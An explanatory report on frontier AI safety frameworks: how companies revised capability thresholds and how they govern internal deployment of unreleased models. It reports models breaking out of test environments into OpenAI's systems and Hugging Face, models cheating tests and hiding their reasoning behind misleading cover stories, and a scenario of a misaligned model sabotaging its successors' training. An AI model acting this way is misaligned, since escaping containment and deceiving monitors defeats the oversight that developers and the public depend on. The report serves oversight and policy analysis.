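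Collman and colleagues also doubt that companies are testing for the right abilities. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause a given harm, but several different sets might each be enough. A model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn almost any skill, or is very good at long-term planning and delegation. A test of biology knowledge could miss a model that is dangerous for either of the other two reasons.

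Abilities also tend to improve together. When a model crosses a threshold on a company's list, it may have crossed others that the company didn't think to include and has prepared no safeguards for. Stelling and colleagues found some support for this worry when they scored the twelve companies on their commitments to look for previously unknown dangers. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored at most 10%.

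Collman and colleagues want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it is creating, how often its tests give false reassurance, and how reliable its safeguards are. They also want it to state how much remaining risk it will accept. They point out that NASA, the US space agency, often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

Some of these criticisms are out of date, because the essay covers frameworks issued between December 2023 and March 2025. OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound, and Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 is the kind of allowance for error the essay recommends. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further limits on the company's assessment of misaligned models, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company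 believes.

The proposed remedy is hard to apply to dangers that no one has thought of. A company can estimate how often its tests miss a danger it has defined, for instance by running them on models known to have the dangerous ability. Nobody has a comparable method for unforeseen dangers, so any figure for those would depend heavily on the estimator's outlook. Collman and colleagues accept that the number may be a guess, but want companies to publish it so that others can challenge it.

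The evaluator METR has since found a case where Anthropic's margin may have been too thin. It examined the company's August report with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

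### Thresholds that change

Anthropic had last revised its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July, a week before the date METR considered. The company has changed its thresholds several times since 2023, and most of the changes made them harder to reach.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its explanation | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help became a "checkpoint" and no longer triggered ASL-3 | At the levels first considered, these abilities did not need ASL-3 | Harder to reach |
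| February 2026 | A test of AI's effect on the pace of progress replaced AI R&D-4, which was about automating an entry-level researcher's job | Part of a complete rewrite; two weeks earlier, the company had said AI R&D-4 was increasingly hard to rule out | Harder to reach |
| April 2026 | Doubling now clearly meant the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear | Harder to reach on one reading, unchanged on the other |
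| May 2026 | The novel-weapons threshold came to depend on replacing scarce specialists | To match the danger of concern more closely | Clearer but narrower |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress would not count | The aim is to catch runaway self-improvement | Harder to reach |

The 2024 change has a good defence. Anthropic said it had adopted the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the danger. Reaching the new checkpoint would still lead to more tests and faster work on safeguards. In the same update, the company made the policy stricter in another area by adding a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

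The timing of the February 2026 change is more troubling, because Anthropic replaced the threshold only two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. The new threshold is reached when AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. AI could probably do a junior researcher's job well before it doubled the pace of progress, so the new threshold is likely to be reached later than the old one. METR found a related gap in the reasoning of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

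Anthropic's rewritten policy still covers the main danger behind AI R&D-4, which was that AI systems might sabotage the company from within. It has a separate threshold for misaligned systems that could plausibly do so. Showing that a system meets this threshold requires less evidence than proving that a model could replace an employee.

Anthropic described the April revision as minor, with no significant change to the policy's substance, though the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" to reflect the company's intent. A second update that month dealt only with governance. Mowshowitz thought the new wording on automated research was harder to follow but acceptable. He was more critical of the May revision, because it considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways of making a novel weapon. A model that found a method that didn't require those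 experts might not cross the threshold.

Despite this history, Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The announcement was in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public. An earlier amendment had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that that model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the system card covers a single model, while the decision concerns where the company's research is heading.

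The announcement is strong evidence against the most cynical explanation of the revisions. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the last change. It could do so early because its policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. As of 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current, so it had not rewritten the threshold afterwards. But it had already dropped its promise to pause, so the announcement had less serious consequences for the company than it might once have had.

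Google DeepMind and xAI have also loosened their wording, with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's version 2.0, from February 2025, gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of "substantially accelerating" AI development. Version 3.0, published that September, referred only to "historical rates". It also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into a single threshold with no numerical benchmark.

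xAI's draft framework from February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July, the company released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. It removed the thresholds from the final version in August. The sequence looks bad, although the draft had left the final tests and numbers open.

Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had always said so, though he conceded that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He is right that the policy's text allowed revision, and thresholds written in 2023 for systems that did not yet exist were bound to need correction.

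A company could publish almost the same announcement whether it was fixing a bad threshold or avoiding an inconvenient one. Publishing reasons, as Anthropic does, helps readers judge which it is doing. It would help more if, for a few releases, companies reported how new models measured up under both the old and the new wording, so readers could see what the change did.

### Tracking smaller abilities

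When Anthropic replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold, it lost an early marker of progress toward automated research. It acknowledges in version 3.4 that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible, but it has not done so.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes basing the whole system on marks of this kind, called *precursory capabilities*, which are the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Standards bodies would draw up a common list of these abilities, perhaps starting from an agreement reached through the Frontier Model Forum, and companies would track these instead of their own differing thresholds. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

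Suppose that automating a research project takes four steps: writing the code, running the experiment, spotting faulty results and choosing what to try next. If a model succeeds at each step half the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole project only 6% of the time (0.5⁴). At 80% per step it completes 41% of projects, and at 95% it completes 81%. A company that tested only complete projects would see few successes at first, then a steep rise, and would notice the model improving much later than a company that tested each step.

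A shared list would also make it harder for a company to change a threshold on its own and would let outsiders compare results from different companies. It would not establish how much risk is acceptable. Pistillo would address the adequacy of safeguards separately, by requiring companies to make safety cases at several stages of development and use them to update their safeguards and frameworks.

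False alarms would be a problem because many of the smaller abilities are ordinary skills. Writing experimental code is useful in almost any laboratory, and a company could not reasonably restrict every model that does it well. The objection by Collman and colleagues also applies here. A model might reach the same result through abilities that are not on the list, or a large jump between models might produce all the listed abilities at once.

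A common list might also go out of date faster than a company's own framework, because a standards body needs many parties to agree on each change. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest public model when the company published its first framework in December 2023. By the time he wrote, about a year later, tests of newer models had revealed dangerous abilities that the framework did not cover, including *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

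## Why models used only inside a company can be dangerous

A company usually uses its newest model for its own software and research work before offering it to anyone else. Many safeguards in the frameworks are required only at external release, which may be too late if the harm starts inside the company. The model itself could cause that harm, and so could an employee who misuses it or a thief who copies it.

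### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment begins when people or other systems inside a company rely on a model's output, whether or not the company later releases the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, in which a company builds a tool that is not yet operational.

Kwon and Casper also require the system to be available "exclusively" inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to that condition because a model that helps train its successor needs much the same scrutiny whether or not customers can also use it. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", meaning those that shape the company's AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other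 models. They reserve "unreleased" for models that few or no outsiders can use.

The wording of the definition matters for a coding agent that all staff use, such as OpenAI's Codex. Because customers can also use Codex, the "exclusively" condition would rule it out as internally deployed, even while it edited OpenAI's own training code. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter gets more than 85% of their AI-written text from Codex. Charnock and colleagues' definition would include a researcher's use of Codex but not a lawyer's contract drafting. The broader definition includes both, although an agent that drafts contracts is much less worrying than one that can launch training runs.

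A trial with a few partners is external deployment, but the company's own use of the model is still internal deployment. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners that April. If internal deployment meant use exclusively inside the company, it would have ended when the first partner began using the model, even though Anthropic's own use had not changed.

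A company deploys a model internally when it relies on the model's work, for example to write or grade tests of another model. A safety test is not deployment, because staff are examining the model and nobody relies on its work. But a model can still be dangerous during a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026).

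A training run in which a model uses tools counts as development rather than internal deployment, because the company isn't yet using the model for work. But the model may still be running code on the company's computers. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran such code during training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It disclosed this in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). A rule that applied only from the start of internal deployment would have missed this danger, so precautions need to depend on what a model can access as well as on whether the company is using it for work.

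### How internal use differs from release

Kwon and Casper compare typical internal and external deployments.

| | Released to customers | Used inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage limits | Fewer restrictions, and sometimes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request |
| Access | Limited permissions through a logged interface | Some staff can rewrite the model's instructions or connect it to other tools and AI systems |
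| Powers | Cannot run code on the company's servers | May read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs |
| Typical work | Serving customers, with little access to the company's sensitive data | AI research, business strategy, analysis of detailed user data |
| Change over time | Separate versions that customers expect to stay stable | Frequent retraining and new connections, with no natural checkpoints |
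| What outsiders see | Reports from users, researchers, journalists and competitors | Mostly what the company chooses to disclose |

These differences reinforce one another. If a chatbot without tools writes a destructive script, somebody still has to run it, but an internal agent with the right permissions could run it itself. Continuous change also makes test results outdated. A model that was safe when it could only suggest code may not be safe a week later, when a team lets it edit code directly.

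The table overstates the contrast, because companies now sell agents that edit their customers' code. But a customer's agent cannot normally change how the next frontier model is trained.

Companies need some unrestricted models for testing, such as the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used in a virology trial. The risk is that staff will use them for other work or give too many people access.

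### How much companies use their own models

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day. This figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

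The median researcher's use, valued at customer prices, rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This fourfold rise in about two months fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

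OpenAI also estimated how often the agents finished a task without human help, because running time and spending don't show how much useful work they do. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

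Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A dishonest agent could do particular damage while monitoring the training of other models, which is one of the tasks agents do well.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind this estimate came from Claude itself.

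The time between a model's first internal use and its release varies widely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could establish only that METR had access three weeks before release, so OpenAI's own use may have started earlier. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for exactly six weeks before announcing it.

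Agents can do a lot of work even in six weeks. If their use doubles every month, the latest six weeks account for about two-thirds of all use to date (1 − 2⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.65).

Companies never release some of the models they use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

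### A misaligned model that shapes its successors

In one of the two scenarios that most worry Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research, 2025), a company uses a misaligned model in its own AI research and loses control of what that research produces.

A model that has learned to hide goals its developers did not intend could gradually pass them on to later models. Staff might ask it to produce training data, write code and grade answers for the next model, and it could alter a little of this material so that the next model shares its goals. The new model might pass its safety tests, partly because the old one helped write them. Staff would then trust the new model with more of the work on its own successor.

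Delaney and colleagues list several places where a model could interfere, including training data, practice tasks, safety tests and the AI systems that grade other models. They warn that small acts of sabotage could build up over generations of models and be hard to detect.

The scenario requires a model with access, a hidden goal and the skill to pass that goal on unnoticed. Access is well documented, since Model 2 was already generating data and writing code. The evidence that current models have lasting hidden goals is much weaker, and deliberately passing one on would be harder than having one.

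Repeated sabotage would also increase the model's risk of being caught. If reviewers catch each harmful change 95% of the time, independently, a model that makes 20 such changes has a 64% chance of getting at least one past them (1 − 0.95²⁰), but the reviewers are almost certain to catch some of the others. The company is fairly safe if it thoroughly investigates the first one caught, but much less safe if it treats each one as an ordinary bug. A 95% catch rate may be hard to maintain as agents produce more work than people can read.

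### A private gain in power

In Apollo's other scenario, the model may do what the company wants. The company uses AI to speed up its research, keeps the results to itself and becomes far more powerful before anyone outside can respond. A small group of its leaders or staff could then control abilities that no competitor or government has.

There is already some evidence of faster progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to open-ended research. Anthropic announced the same month that it had met its threshold for automated research.

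If a company progressed at twice the normal rate and released nothing for a year, it would have made two years of ordinary progress that the public could not see. It would also have a reason to keep its best models to itself because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, releasing a model that speeds up AI research helps competitors speed up their own.

Such a lead would be hard to keep secret, because frontier research requires huge amounts of computing power and many employees. Competitors may also be accelerating at a similar rate. In that case, no company would pull far ahead of the others, but all of them could move far ahead of the public.

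### Theft and misuse by insiders

Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models are a "prime target" for theft and sabotage, including by states, and that the industry's security is probably not good enough to stop such attackers.

Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model may get abilities that nobody outside the company has prepared for, whereas customers already have a released model's abilities in a restricted form. Delaney and colleagues think outsiders would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder.

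An employee may be able to cause harm with a company's internal model without stealing it. Delaney and colleagues analyse insider threats in terms of means, motive and opportunity. A powerful model with few refusals provides the means and staff access provides the opportunity, so the company depends heavily on vetting and monitoring to address motive. An insider could use the model to plan a cyberattack, copy its weights for a foreign government or secretly alter it. These risks make it more significant that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders.

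### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

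Her sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, rewards passing a test, so a more capable model may find ways to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading models' written reasoning to monitor them, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story."

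Some staff think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

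Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the claim that the models are hard to contain fits what both companies have disclosed about their tests. Since so many people talked, a company would probably struggle to hide a dramatic advance for long, though leaks are a poor substitute for measurements.

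### Reasons to worry less about internal use

A company has far fewer employees than customers, and it knows who they are. If one person in 100,000 would use a model to attempt a mass-casualty attack, a product with 500 million users would have about 5,000 such users. A company with 5,000 employees would probably have none, even before vetting. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that this difference is part of why companies accept weaker safeguards for internal use.

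Internal use is arguably safer because only vetted employees have access to the model. This argument is strong for ordinary misuse, especially for biological weapons, where much of the danger comes from giving many strangers expert help. It is weaker for spies, who may seek a job at the company to get that access. It offers almost no reassurance about misalignment, because vetting employees does not check the model itself. Thousands of agents running on the same weights may also share a flaw, so the company cannot rely on them to check one another as thousands of different people might.

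Nor does all serious harm require wide access. The models that reached real computer systems during tests did so without any customers.

Another objection is that strict limits on internal use would delay safety research. Staff have to run a model to find its flaws, and OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. If staff couldn't use a new model until they had shown it to be safe, they might never be able to gather evidence of its safety.

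OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that narrower limits can disrupt work less. When the company required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. By these figures, total use fell by about 2%.

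The restriction therefore left most of the computing power available for other research, which could include safety work, so it did little to slow the company's research overall. Limiting what one model can access may be a good way to contain that model, but it won't do much to prevent a rapid private gain in power if the company can move its computing power to another model.

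## What the frameworks say about internal use

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all mention internal use, but they require much less before staff start using a model than before customers do. OpenAI has the strictest rule, which requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind reviews some internal uses in advance. Anthropic mainly promises to publish an account of the risk, possibly weeks after staff start using the model.

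### Google DeepMind's "high-risk" uses

Google DeepMind has separate rules for misuse by people and for the risks of automated research and misalignment. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company requires safeguards such as refusals and account checks "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Staff could therefore use a model without these safeguards even after it had crossed the biology threshold. The company must still judge that the model's weights are adequately secured, with no exemption for internal use.

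Google's reason is that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the danger of employees misusing such a model. It says it is monitoring for future insider risks but does not need further measures now.

The rules for automated research and misalignment go further. Once a model reaches a threshold in either area, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model and before any "high-risk internal deployment". A glossary added in April 2026 defines this as a release restricted to Google employees, for uses that could enable severe threat scenarios. Google's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

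The definition covers the most worrying uses but leaves many cases unclear. An agent that runs whole experiments presumably counts and one that drafts emails presumably doesn't, but an agent that writes training code for a researcher to check is harder to classify. The words "restricted to Google employees" also may not cover a model that Google has already released and later gives new powers over its research. Google considers internal risks when it reviews a model before release, but it cannot assess powers it has not yet decided to grant.

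Timing is a bigger problem. The review of high-risk uses applies only to models that have reached a threshold. Google requires the full assessment that would show this before a model's first external release, but not before staff start working with the model. It checks new versions for jumps in ability during development, and it can learn something from the pace of its own research. But if a model spent six months inside the company, as GPT-4 did at OpenAI, most of that time could pass without a full assessment. At the threshold for accelerated research, even an early assessment would come late, because a model reaches that threshold only after it "has been used" to speed up AI development.

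Google promises to periodically assess any model that reaches its Stealth and Situational Awareness level, taking high-risk internal uses into account. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk without adding safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. That judgement depends on alignment tests, which a model at this level may be able to recognise.

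### OpenAI's "large-scale" use

At the High biology threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, so it too lets staff use the model without them. At the High cyber threshold, it must also have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that could get around OpenAI's isolation and monitoring might leave the company unable to track any other risk. The same passage mentions models that can act for long periods without direction, and people have since disputed whether the rule applies to models without that ability.

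OpenAI does not define "large-scale". Its rule depends on how much its staff use a model, whereas Google's depends on what staff use it for. Five agents that control access to model weights would probably be a high-risk deployment at Google but might not be a large-scale one at OpenAI. Ten thousand agents drafting contracts might be large-scale at OpenAI but not high-risk at Google.

To show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, OpenAI can use any of five arguments for each way the harm might happen:

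- The model is not capable enough to carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It consistently acts on human values, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It consistently follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop the harmful action.
- It lacks the access it would need.

The argument about access is strong for a chatbot but weak for an agent that already has permission to launch training runs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects most strongly to the arguments about values and instructions, because OpenAI seems willing to base them on tests of behaviour. A model could pass such tests by misbehaving very rarely. If it did something catastrophic once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If staff then gave it a million tasks, they could expect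 about ten catastrophic actions.

At the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. This is a strange gap, because the threshold describes a model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers and so is entirely about internal use. The same critique tentatively suggested that OpenAI should require misalignment safeguards at this threshold too.

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The gap made little difference because OpenAI also rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, which has stricter requirements. It would matter more for a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking. Such a model may be unlikely, since both skills depend heavily on programming.

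OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical threshold and for those OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The safeguards must work against malicious insiders and outsiders, and against misaligned models. However, OpenAI's rule to halt "further development" does not clearly stop staff from using the version they already have.

OpenAI has a better rule than Google on when to test, because it tests major new agents before deploying them, even if only its staff will use them. If it forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will also choose a version to assess at that stage. But OpenAI does not say that it must test an ordinary frontier model intended for customers before using it internally.

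OpenAI's legal-compliance framework applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, and only for risks from a model getting around oversight. The framework describes danger levels that OpenAI's main framework lacks, including one for a model that can reliably avoid detection even when monitors read its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory.

### Anthropic's disclosure rule

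Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it poses significantly greater risks related to misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, the reports cover any internal model that the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

If Anthropic decides, between reports, that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision. It has no deadline for making the decision. If staff begin using a model on 1 March and Anthropic decides on 10 April, the analysis is due by 10 May, 70 days after staff began using the model.

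If Anthropic instead announced a model after six weeks of internal use, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, and took two weeks to judge its risks, the analysis would be due two days after the announcement. Outsiders would then learn about the risks of internal use no sooner than they learned about the product.

The rule also leaves out misuse by employees. Even if an internal model were far better than any public one at designing biological weapons, Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis unless the model also posed greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic's advice to the industry on biological weapons covers harm through products or stolen weights, but it also does not mention staff who use internal tools.

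At its automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that restrict everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is the most demanding clause on staff use in the three frameworks, but it is advice to the industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow.

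Anthropic promises to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. These promises have mattered more since Anthropic met the threshold in November 2026, but the policy sets no date for finishing the logging system.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which is the closest thing to a check before internal use. Anthropic does not say whether giving staff a new model is one of these decisions. If it starts using a high-risk internal model between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether that decision still looks reasonable. This review happens after use has begun, so it can help the company learn from a mistake but not prevent it.

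Publishing afterwards is still useful, because otherwise outsiders might never have learned of the unreleased Model 2.

### Coverage at each threshold

| Threshold | Does it restrict internal use in advance? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Only through security | Judge that the weights are secure enough |
| Google DeepMind, stealth and situational awareness | Yes, for "high-risk" uses | Find the remaining risk acceptable and reassess it periodically |
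| Google DeepMind, automated research | Yes, for "high-risk" uses | Find the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case |
| OpenAI, High biology | Only through security | Apply High security controls |
| OpenAI, High cyber | Yes, for "large-scale" use | Apply High security controls and misalignment safeguards |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Only through security | Apply High security controls |
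| OpenAI, Critical | Yes, from development onwards | Halt development until it has specified safeguards, and reduce risk during development |
| Anthropic, biology | Only through security | Maintain ASL-3 security |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | No | Publish its analysis, possibly after use begins |
| Anthropic, automated research | No | Publish its analysis, log all critical AI development and test alignment |

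Meta's critical threshold can apply before release because it covers models that would be dangerous to keep developing. Its high threshold depends on what could happen if Meta deployed the model.

In METR's comparison from December 2025, Microsoft had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon and xAI had them only for deployment, so those conditions covered internal use only if "deployment" included it. xAI's newer framework leaves the decision to an overall judgement of risk. A condition for halting development only partly addresses internal use, since a company could stop training a model and still use it.

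### What companies do before staff get a model

A company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it had completed all its outside tests for cyberattack ability, scheming and situational awareness before broad internal deployment. Another said its outside tests finished afterwards. Both may have complied with their frameworks, since none of the clauses above requires outside tests before staff use a model.

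OpenAI described a much stricter process in November 2026. A model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools and examines the resulting alerts when deciding whether to release the model.

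This process closes much of the gap at OpenAI, because the review does not depend on whether the model has reached a cyber threshold or whether staff use it on a large scale. But OpenAI described the process in a separate statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, while version 2 of its framework remained in force. The company could therefore change it without amending the framework.

System cards now cover internal use in more detail too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of less than a page on internal deployment. Another section, of about five pages, reports forecasts of misaligned behaviour made by simulating the work that staff give to Codex. In the card's overview, OpenAI says it protected its internal work on Astra by isolating it more strictly and encrypting copies of the model saved during training. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* of November also has a section on internal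 deployment.

These sections give outsiders information they would not otherwise have, but companies publish them only when they release a model, too late to warn anyone before internal use begins. A company may not publish a system card for a model it never releases.

### Why the gaps exist

The companies built their frameworks largely around the decision to release a product, which has a date, a responsible executive and a list of conditions to meet. Internal use often starts with a few researchers and spreads from team to team, so there may be no obvious day to hold a review. Many standard safeguards are also designed for products with customers. Google's list of safeguards against misuse includes account moderation, user verification and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), most of which make little sense for a company's own research agents.

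There was never a good reason to take precautions only at release. The biosafety levels on which Anthropic based its ASLs govern how staff handle pathogens inside a laboratory. Suitable safeguards for internal use also exist. Google's list for automated research and misalignment includes monitoring, audits and limits on what a model can do.

The rules on misuse are weaker because companies trust their staff. Google relies on the same basic controls at all its current misuse thresholds, no matter how far a model exceeds them. That is reasonable while few employees have access and somebody checks what they do. It becomes harder to defend as models become more powerful, because one dishonest employee could do more damage. Anthropic's advice about restricting even the chief executive is based on the opposite assumption, that a company should not have to trust anyone completely.

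Reviews before internal use could also slow research. If a company produces a new version every week and a full review takes two weeks, the next version arrives before the review is finished. OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and Google uses lighter tests to decide when a later version needs a full assessment. A company could instead review a set of permissions once, let any similar model work within them, and review again only when it wants to grant more. Anthropic already accepts that one risk analysis can cover a broad category of models.

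Companies want to keep unreleased models secret, because details could help competitors or attract thieves. OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", a term that could exclude an agent that only staff use. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it doesn't promise to tell the public. Anthropic discloses more, though it can remove trade secrets from its public reports.

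A company's need for secrecy is a reason to limit what it discloses, but not to weaken its safeguards. It can test its agents before staff use them, restrict what the agents can access and monitor their work without publishing anything.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2023 framework had only one sentence on misalignment, which required dependable evidence that a model would not start Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. The April 2025 version added safeguards for large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this much better but criticized OpenAI for never saying how much evidence would be enough.

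Anthropic's 2023 policy applied its deployment safeguards to internal use as well as release. The company now has fewer fixed rules about what it must do before using a model internally, although outsiders can learn more about its internal models from its Risk Reports.

Google's April 2026 revision defined high-risk internal deployment and explained how the company would assess misalignment risk at its new stealth threshold. Until then, Google had treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory area. The revision did not add a deadline for assessing models before internal use.

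OpenAI may soon make the largest change. Constantin reported that it decided to rewrite its framework after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It is working on a framework to make this a formal practice. Such a rule would apply earlier than most current ones, because this training usually happens before staff start using a model for their work.

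## The 2026 test case: OpenAI's Astra models

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest threshold in its framework. The company slowed some of its training and released Astra four weeks later. It then cancelled the next version and released the one after that. These decisions show how a framework works when a model gets close to the top threshold, but they are hard to interpret because a July security breach caused by other OpenAI models had already pushed the company to change its practices.

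### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack. It ran the tests in closed environments and switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the scores would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models gained access to the internet, broke into parts of the company's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, played a smaller part, and Astra was not involved.

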